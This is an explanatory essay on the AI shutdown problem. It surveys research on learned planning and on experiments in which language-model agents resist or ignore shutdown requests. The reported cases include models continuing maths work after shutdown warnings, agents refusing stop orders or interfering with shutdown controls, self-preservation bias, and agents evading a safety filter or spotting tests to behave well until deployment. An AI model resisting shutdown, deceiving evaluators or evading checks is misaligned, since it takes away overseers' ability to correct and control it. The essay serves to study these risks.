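In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. He imagines someone who finds another person's pet albino snake unattended. A person who has learned not to steal will walk away, and the extra options of killing the snake or scaring children with it make little difference. If all goals compatible with past experience were equally likely, each extra option would make walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that AI systems learn features such as theft and apply them to situations they have never encountered. An agent could learn to honour shutdown requests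 in the same way.

The experiments support Thorstad's objection. The chess network would rarely have made a legal move on a board with three queens if training had left its behaviour in unvisited states unconstrained. CoinRun agents from separate training runs all tended to run right, though many other goals would have fitted their training. In a related maze test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Choosing at random would have given about 50 percent.

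The number n also depends on how we divide the world into states. Three rooms give a bound of 75 percent. If we describe each room as a hundred separate positions, the bound rises above 99 percent, though the agent's real options are the same.

Rejecting equal chances doesn't tell us which goals training favours. Let each goal that favours shutdown be w times as likely as each goal that doesn't. If there are n of the second kind for every one of the first, the chance that the agent shuts down is

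w / (w + n)

If n is 99, w has to be 891 for that chance to reach 90 percent. Training could produce such a strong preference if the agent had learned a general feature such as "comply when an operator asks", but it could equally produce a strong preference in the other direction. The agents in CoinRun and the maze had strong preferences among compatible goals, but the goals they learned, "run right" and "go to yellow", were not the ones their designers intended. Shutdown tests on language models give more direct evidence about which features a large network learns.

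Thorstad agrees that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and that adding more would improve safety. Even a little variety may help a lot. In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test. But the researchers already knew that they had to vary the coin's position.

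## Can a system trained without a planner still learn to plan?

A model-free learner can learn to plan, because "model-free" describes only how it is trained. The checkpoint agent could not, because no setting of the four numbers in its table would make it a planner. But a neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers, and with some settings it predicts what its actions will do. If those settings lead to more reward, training can find them, even though nobody supplied a model of the world or rewarded accurate predictions.

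Some behaviour that looks like amortized anticipation may therefore be hidden planning. The most detailed evidence that training can produce a hidden planner comes from a puzzle game.

### A network that solves box puzzles

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

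*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, and this memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version that later researchers studied most, the network updates its memory three times before each move. The designers gave it no search procedure and no model of the game. The paper reports that it still solved considerably more puzzles when the researchers made it wait before its first move. Waiting wouldn't help a system that only looks up a stored response, but it might help one that applies a complicated set of learned rules, so the result doesn't settle whether the network plans.

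In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a network of this design. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets that evaluation influence what it does. They trained their agent for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 puzzles with four boxes.

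The researchers looked for plans using *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could predict one of the four directions or "never". Its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square, so it had just 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve puzzles by itself. Probes that read the board instead of the network's memory did far worse. The memory therefore contained information about the agent's later moves that a simple classifier couldn't get from the board.

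When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles the network began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These cases are the paper's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how often this happens.

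The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately as the network kept updating its memory. Among copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes could read more accurately also tended to solve more extra puzzles when given five steps to wait.

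### Rewriting the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the network's memory to see whether its behaviour would change too. They built puzzles with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. In the memory, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" at each square on the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading into the long route at its start. They counted the change as a success if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

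| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 puzzles of each type were rotated and reflected versions of only 25 designs. Results varied widely between random patterns, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But random damage to the memory would be unlikely to make an agent complete a puzzle by one particular longer route nine times in ten.

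Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network trained on 10-by-10 boards. They found that certain parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction. High activity at a square means a box there will later move that way. The network's learned connections extend a path a little further at each update and place negative values at walls and other obstacles. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative values travel back along it and erase it, which lets another path take its place. When two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

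The simulated forager's low values also spread backwards, but only over several years in which it starved. In the Sokoban network, the spread happens within a single puzzle and involves pushes that the agent hasn't made. The network is planning at run time, because it compares possible routes before it acts.

To test how much the network relies on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the proportion by 41.3 percent. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

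A follow-up, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), compared recurrent networks with two and four layers. The two-layer network's plans were less complete at first but caught up over the next few steps. A network too shallow to finish a plan before its first move can apparently keep working on the plan while playing.

It is less clear how often other networks learn to plan. A network whose memory is laid out like the board is well suited to tracing paths, and Sokoban is hard to play well without thinking ahead. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

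### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero. The full engine combines this network with a tree search, but the researchers used the network alone. Without the search, the network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

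The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning move. They kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network didn't, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve these. In one, White gives up a knight, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. A network that looks ahead should choose the knight move because of the rook move that follows.

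They tested this with *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice of move. They ran the network on the changed board, then copied its internal activity for a single square into a run on the original board. If the output changed a lot, the activity for that square carried information that mattered to the choice. In the tenth layer, patching the third move's landing square had an average effect large enough to cut the correct move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. For the most sensitive unrelated square, the average effect would cut it only to about 37 percent. They could also use a probe to identify the third move's landing square from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

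Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they showed that the network looks ahead but did not show that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

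The most serious challenge comes from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked, although the effects were somewhat smaller. The network represented the later moves of the winning line, and disturbing those representations made the right move less likely.

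A general preference for safe play, which grew stronger in the late layers, seems to have overridden the look-ahead. About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

This network therefore seems to contain both a planner and a stored tendency to avoid threats, and the stored tendency sometimes determines the move even when the planner has found a checkmate. Daw and colleagues proposed that planning and habit compete similarly in rats. So even when a network contains a planner, a particular precaution may not have come from planning.

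### What a general agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, whatever its design or training. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term more broadly, including for video generators and learned simulators.

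The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and a route from any state to any other. The agent can see which state it is in and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is between 0 and 1.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the checkpoint sends stopped agents back to the start instead of ending the episode, and we want to know how often it stops them. We tell the agent to attempt the checkpoint ten times and achieve one of two results, either at most r stops or more than r stops. We arrange the task so that the agent's actions reveal which result it is trying for.

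When r is 0, a good agent tries to be stopped more than r times, because that is almost certain to happen. By the time r reaches 9, being stopped at most r times is almost certain, so the agent switches to that goal somewhere in between. If the checkpoint stops half of all attempts, a perfect agent switches at r = 5, because the chance of being stopped at most r times is 38 percent when r is 4 and 62 percent when r is 5. The value of r at the switch is always within one of the average number of stops. A switch at 5 out of 10 therefore puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a switch at 50 out of 100 puts it between 0.49 and 0.51. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole model.

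An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, δ is 0.5. When P is also 0.5, the error could be as large as 32 percentage points for an agent that handles sequences of 11 subgoals, but no more than 10 points for one that handles 101. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore contain a fairly accurate model, even if it often fails.

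The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a danger that occurs 1 percent of the time, the same agent with 101 subgoals could be wrong by 2 percentage points, twice the danger's probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without any information that the danger exists. A rare threat of shutdown might be such a danger.

In a small test, Richens and colleagues trained agents in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their world.

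### Why a narrow agent escapes the theorem

The proof needs an agent that will accept many different goals, because each choice reveals only a little about the world and an agent with one task makes only one choice. If an agent pulls the lever in the original example, we can infer that the chance of a stop is probably above 10 percent, but not whether it is 20 percent or 90. Similarly, an animal's fattening in autumn shows only that preparing benefited its ancestors on balance. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals that it must reach at the very next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Amortized anticipation without a world model therefore remains possible in narrow systems.

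Even for general agents, the theorem shows only that the information is in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, an agent could satisfy the theorem by looking up the right action for every goal and every history in an enormous table. No real agent could store a table like that for long goals, so a general agent probably computes many of its answers when it needs them, but this is a practical argument and not part of the proof.

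Richens and colleagues explain that an older theorem shows much less than its strong wording suggests. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed set of responses as the model, but the response could be identical in every state. If a room's temperature happened to be steadiest with the heater always on, a heater with no sensor or switch would count as a model of the room.

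### Telling hidden planning from a stored response

Suppose a network has learned to press the button that disables its off switch. A researcher could test whether this response depends on what the button does by moving the button or making the tile harmless, much as experimenters devalue a rat's food. As in the Sokoban studies, the researcher could also give the agent extra time before it acts, or look for a prediction of the interruption inside the network and change it.

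For the second of these, the researcher would need many grids. In some, the agent would be interrupted unless it pressed the button. In others, the tile would be visible but a wall would keep the agent from reaching it. A probe that detects only the tile would give the same result in both cases, whereas one that detects a predicted interruption would not. The researcher could then suppress the prediction. If the agent stopped pressing the button but otherwise behaved normally, the prediction was probably guiding it. If it still pressed the button, it was more likely using a stored response.

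The A2C agents that disabled their off switch in 2017 were probably not planning. They had small networks and trained on a single layout, so a stored response would have been enough. Sokoban agents train on puzzles with many layouts, where a fixed sequence of moves that solves one puzzle won't solve the next. Varied training therefore makes hidden planning more likely, but also makes stored responses general enough to pass simple behavioural tests.

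Failing to find planning is weaker evidence than finding it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), eight extra thinking steps helped more on hard puzzles as training went on, but less on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve the medium ones without extra time. An agent that gains nothing from extra time may just have an easy task. A probe can also fail because the researcher looked for the wrong concept, or because the network stores the right one in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

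### Training a planner's choices into a policy

A designer can also remove planning from a system by recording what a planner chooses in many situations and training a policy to make the same choices without searching. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues did this for difficult movement tasks, with a planner that used a learned model to choose its movements. They found that they could train a policy to reproduce the planner's behaviour without any loss of performance.

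A policy trained to copy a planner can prepare for a threat that has never harmed any agent. The planner that read the checkpoint's code in a manual entered it because it predicted that the checkpoint would otherwise stop it. A policy trained to copy that planner would enter the code too, although the checkpoint had never stopped either of them. Like other stored responses, this one would continue after the checkpoint was gone, unless the training had included cases in which the planner did not enter the code.

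A network trained to copy a search can also depart from it in unfamiliar situations. Leela's network learned to match the moves that a tree search had favoured. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1 percent of the weight to the right move, which the network had rejected. Such positions had probably never come up in the network's training, so it applied a caution that works in most games. The full engine found the right moves again when it searched for long enough. The researchers see a parallel in language models, where reinforcement learning trains successful chains of written reasoning back into the model.

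A network trained to copy a planner may also learn to plan. Jenner and colleagues note that their network learned to look ahead even though it was trained on the search results of an earlier version of Leela. They suggest that the transformer trained on Stockfish's scores, which has a similar design and strength, may have done the same.

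## Do language-model agents avoid shutdown from habit or from reasoning?

Language-model agents could avoid shutdown from habit or from reasoning, because training can store responses in them and they can also reason in words before they act. Developers first train such a model to predict human writing, which includes stories of people who fight to stay alive and machines that resist being switched off. They then train it on example conversations and on preferences between answers, and often use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. If a model writes that it won't be able to submit its answers if the machine shuts down, and then compares ways to prevent this, it is planning at run time. A model that carries on after a shutdown notice as it would after any other interruption may be using a stored response.

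Experiments have found that some agents do avoid or ignore shutdown, but none of them isolates the cause.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment comes from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), and is described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen leading models each worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. They acted after the warning but before the shutdown, so their resistance was preemptive.

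Instructions greatly changed how often the models avoided shutdown. When the user told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the user added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 percent when the user gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

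Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions. The user had asked them to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, resistance disappeared in all three models tested once the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. It was also absent when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is when a drive to survive should have been strongest.

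A one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the test on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs even though its system prompt told it to allow one. The original researchers reported 23.4 percent in the same condition. With instructions like DeepMind's, the model did not resist in any of another 100 runs, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

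GPT-5 and o3 resisted shutdown about nine times in ten when nobody had told them to comply, and o4-mini sometimes resisted even when told to comply. Thorstad therefore understates the original result when he argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. He is right that the experiment used a single task and that resistance did no serious harm.

The effect of clear instructions doesn't prove that the models had been confused without them. An agent could resist a shutdown because it understood that the shutdown would stop it from finishing, and still obey a firm enough order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning is more direct evidence of confusion, because it often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When the DeepMind team sent the notice after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have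 had as much reason to resist then, so the unfinished task seems to have mattered more than the shutdown itself.

### Shutdown requests during programming work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on more realistic work. They took recorded sessions of agents doing programming tasks, cut them off partway through, inserted a request to stop and logged the model's response. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse. Before choosing, it could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

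Failures to stop were uncommon. They made up 0.8 percent of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. In a smaller set of tests, the researchers sent the requests as plain text, with no signature to check. On Terminal-Bench 2, most models then failed to stop much more often:

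| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Some of the failures in the right-hand column may be sensible caution, because an attacker could also insert a plain-text request. When the researchers planted false requests in files and other data that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. The signature check may not be the only reason for the lower rates, because the same set-up also told agents who their operator was and gave them an explicit action for stopping.

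Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 60.8 percent of failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been misunderstandings, since in 18.5 percent of the failures in the developer sessions the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

The agents' stated reasons varied. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent remarked that the request looked suspicious in 38.6 percent of failures and put the task first in 22 percent. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in 52.1 percent of failures. When Kimi received an order to stop because it had nearly used up its token budget, it responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

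One of the six requests resembles the devaluation tests on rats. In it, the agent learned that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes, so finishing no longer had any value. With the signature check available, this request produced the fewest failures in all three settings. In the developer sessions, the failure rate was 0.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a direct order to stop. The agents' behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on whether the task still matters. However, the word "cancelled" could also trigger a stored response, and without the signature check, an order from a human overseer produced the fewest failures.

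Biyani and colleagues point out that their method doesn't test whether agents try to keep an operator from sending a request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents more opportunity to act beforehand. Each of its seven office-style tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In two of the tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with controls that would shut down a machine or end another model's training. Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those 86.

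The agents were much more likely to break the rules when they couldn't finish any other way. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more runs out of 210. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. These figures combine all seven tasks, and neither of the two shutdown tasks threatened the model itself.

### Four explanations that overlap

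Researchers have proposed that agents avoid shutdown because reinforcement learning has strengthened a habit of finishing tasks, because they reason that a shutdown would interfere with their goal, because they have learned the behaviour from text about AI, or because their instructions conflict. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent, since reinforcement learning and text are possible origins of the behaviour, while reasoning happens when the agent acts. For example, a model could learn through reinforcement to reason about how to get around obstacles, and then treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle.

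Reinforcement learning could build a habit of avoiding shutdown even if no shutdowns occur in training. If a grader rewards only finished tasks, policy-gradient training strengthens whatever behavior got successful attempts past missing files and failed commands. The agent may then respond to a shutdown notice in the same way. Tests by Biyani and colleagues give this some support. On SWE-bench, agents failed to stop 0.3 percent of the time when the request came near the start of a session and 1.2 percent of the time when it came near the end, when they also claimed more often to be nearly finished.

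On Terminal-Bench 2, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 percent near the start to 2.9 percent near the end, largely because it expressed suspicion less often. The main cause can therefore differ between settings. A model could also learn a tendency to finish tasks from human writing rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compares versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that its developers released from different stages of training. Each version answered 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, deceiving people and making copies of itself. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

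| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After all reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rise during early reinforcement learning was only six scenarios, and at its peak a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on just 55 percent of the answers. The later fall was much larger, at 26 scenarios. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5 percent after training on example answers to 22.4 percent at the end of training.

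Reinforcement learning on checkable problems therefore didn't make this behaviour more common in the finished models. Part of the fall could come from the test's limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the limit may have cut off some later answers before they reached a decision. The test also scored written answers, whereas a habit of finishing tasks would be clearest in an agent with work left to do.

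Training on preferences may push in the other direction. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of answers determine the reward. OLMo's rise from 25.0 to 38.2 percent during preference training is consistent with this. But OLMo went through preference training before reinforcement learning, so its results can't show what either would have done alone. It would be cleaner to compare one copy of a model trained on human preferences with another trained on checkable tasks.

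### With and without written reasoning

If agents avoid shutdown because they reason about it, preventing them from reasoning in words should reduce the behaviour. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite when models advised on replacing software. They gave a model the benchmark scores of an installed system and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the installed system and once as the candidate. They counted self-preservation bias when the model advised keeping the installed system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

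| Model | Little or no written reasoning | More written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |

In these models, the bias looks more like a quick response that reasoning partly corrects. A comparison with a neutral adviser's answers showed that the installed system's resistance caused most of the inconsistency, so it can't be explained by models arguing equally for whichever role they are given.

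Reasoning may also help a model recognize that it is being tested. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B showed the bias in 33.2 percent of scenarios normally and 19.7 percent when told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. The same statement made little difference to a version without written reasoning, which showed the bias in 76.6 percent of scenarios without it and 78.7 percent with it.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a result in the other direction, from asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether it would object to being turned off. Without extended reasoning, the model tended to deny any preference for survival, but with longer reasoning it became more willing to express one. The denial could itself be a habit learned in safety training.

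Written reasoning can either weaken or strengthen signs of self-preservation, depending on the model and the question. Both experiments measured models' answers, and neither put the models in a situation where they could avoid being shut down. Turning off written reasoning doesn't rule out planning either, because a network may still plan internally.

### Learning from text about AI

The best causal evidence for any of the four explanations concerns training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for many goals, as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources would be. For some models, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of artificial documents describing AI systems in situations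 like those in one set of questions. A second set of questions had no matching documents and tested whether the effects carried over.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

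Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, so ordinary writing about AI seems to teach some of this behaviour. Adding stories of misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and only on the first set. After further training on example conversations and preferences, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time on the first set, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

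These were small models choosing between two written options, and shutdown was only one of several topics. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives some evidence that such effects can extend to longer interactions. Researchers fine-tuned a model on short answers that argued for its own continued operation, partly on the grounds that a shutdown would lose unfinished work. The model then made the same case in conversations of up to eight turns. In one, as a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts, it pleaded to keep running but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

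### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would give one model the maths test before and after reinforcement learning, with and without written reasoning, and with clear and conflicting instructions, for eight conditions in total. If the model resisted shutdown only after reinforcement learning, and still did so without written reasoning, a stored habit of finishing tasks would be the most likely explanation. If the resistance disappeared without written reasoning, the reasoning probably caused it. If it appeared only under conflicting instructions, even before reinforcement learning, confusion would be more likely. Repeating the experiment on a model trained without text about AI would test whether the resistance was learned from such text.

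OLMo-3 is suitable because its training stages are public, but it may not be capable enough to resist shutdown in the maths test. OpenAI and xAI have not released copies of o3, GPT-5 or Grok 4 from before reinforcement learning, so outside researchers can't run the comparison on the models that resisted most.

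## Should AI systems be graded by their architecture?

Before a company switches on a new system, it may want to know whether the system could come to resist being switched off. One proposal is to grade the system by its architecture, meaning how it works out what to do. The grades would run from passive stability through feedback to run-time planning, and assessors would expect resistance only from systems in the top grade. Computer scientists already use similar scales. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, sorts agents by how far ahead they look, from agents that don't consider the future to planners with an infinite horizon.

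### The case for the scale

A simple machine usually gets no usable warning of interference. While someone reaches for a thermostat's plug, the room stays at the same temperature, so the thermostat has nothing to respond to. Once the power is off, it can't respond. A planner, however, may have a world model that includes operators, plugs and the effect of pulling one out. It can then predict that being unplugged would make it fail at its task, and compare ways to prevent the unplugging.

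The scale would also be convenient. An assessor could grade a system from its design before anyone built it, without giving a dangerous system a chance to misbehave. Most software doesn't plan, so regulators could concentrate on the systems that do.

### Resistance without foresight

However, a system can resist a shutdown without predicting it if its training rewarded the resistance. The policy-gradient learner that pulls the lever at the checkpoint does this, and the A2C agents that disabled their off switch in 2017 probably did too. An assessor using the scale would place both below the planners and expect neither to resist.

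Langlois and Everitt mention another case, from work by Saunders and colleagues. A learned filter screened an agent's actions, and the agent learned to produce adversarial examples, inputs that cause such a filter to make mistakes. Rewarding the agent whenever it got past the filter could produce this behaviour without any planning.

Planners don't always resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's idealized planner ignores interruptions, and so does value iteration, a standard planning method that calculates the value of every state from a model of the world. Langlois and Everitt point out that value iteration solves the same equation as Q-learning, and that equation leaves out overrides. If its model of the checkpoint contains only what follows from each action, walking is worth 10 and pulling the lever is worth 9, so it walks. If a designer adds the override to the model as an event that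 happens to the agent on the road, walking is worth 5, so the same method pulls the lever. A chess engine searches further ahead than most machines, but it can't plan to protect its power supply because its model contains only the board.

### What planning adds

A defender of the scale could accept all this and reply that planners are still more dangerous, because they can respond to new threats and combine several methods. Suppose operators can stop a machine with a button, a power switch or a remote command. If training included only the button, a stored response may cover only the button, whereas a planner whose model includes all three can prepare for all of them.

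When several means must be combined, a planner's advantage over a trial-and-error learner depends partly on whether training rewards partial progress. Suppose that blocking all three threats takes five actions in the right order, and the machine has 20 actions to choose from at each step. If only the complete sequence earns extra reward, random attempts will find it about once in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, tries, whereas a planner can search for it inside its model. If each correct step earns some reward, the learner can find the steps one at a time, in about 20 tries each, or 100 in all.

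This defence justifies part of the scale, because once a system has some tendency to resist, its architecture helps an assessor judge how many kinds of interference the resistance could cover. But an assessor can't always tell from a design whether a system plans. The Sokoban networks learned to plan without a built-in planner, and the chess transformer played well in unfamiliar positions without built-in search.

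Systems can also move between grades. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents that use slow, deliberate reasoning to find a good plan, after which developers retrain a faster part of the agent to do the same thing without planning. The agent's grade would fall while its behaviour stayed the same. Osogami also notes that much of the reasoning ability of language-model agents comes from computation they do while running, such as tree search. If one company used a model to give immediate answers and another used the same model inside a search program, an assessor would have to grade each use separately.

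A high grade is therefore a good reason to test a system against threats it has never met, but a low grade doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Grading by training history

An assessor could instead ask whether training or selection ever rewarded the system for avoiding interference. This test would classify the policy-gradient agent correctly. It would also distinguish between two Q-learners that have identical code but log different actions after an override. If one logs the action that was executed and the other logs the action it had proposed, only the second learns to avoid the override.

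The assessor needs detailed records for this, including what the training objective was, whether anyone interrupted the learner, how the log recorded any interruption and whether the learner went on exploring. The assessor must also know whether developers chose among several finished systems, since that choice can favor behavior that the learner's own training neither rewarded nor penalized. Nobody can list every passage of text that might have taught a large language model to resist.

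Even complete records would show only what training rewarded, which may differ from what the learner acquired. A learner may never find the rewarded response if, for example, disabling the checkpoint requires a six-digit code that it is unlikely to guess. It may also respond to situations that its training never included. For example, a habit of getting past failed commands may extend to shutdown notices.

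### Grading by behaviour

An assessor can test a system's behaviour without its training records. They would try many kinds of interference, such as moving the button, cutting the power or sending a remote command. They would also test cases where resistance brings no benefit, to see whether the system resists out of habit.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that such tests will fail for very advanced agents. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it what looks like an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent might escape, and if it is fake, the agent might notice and behave well until deployment. Cohen thinks a technique could work for years on agents that can't recognize a test without providing any evidence that it would work on agents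 that can.

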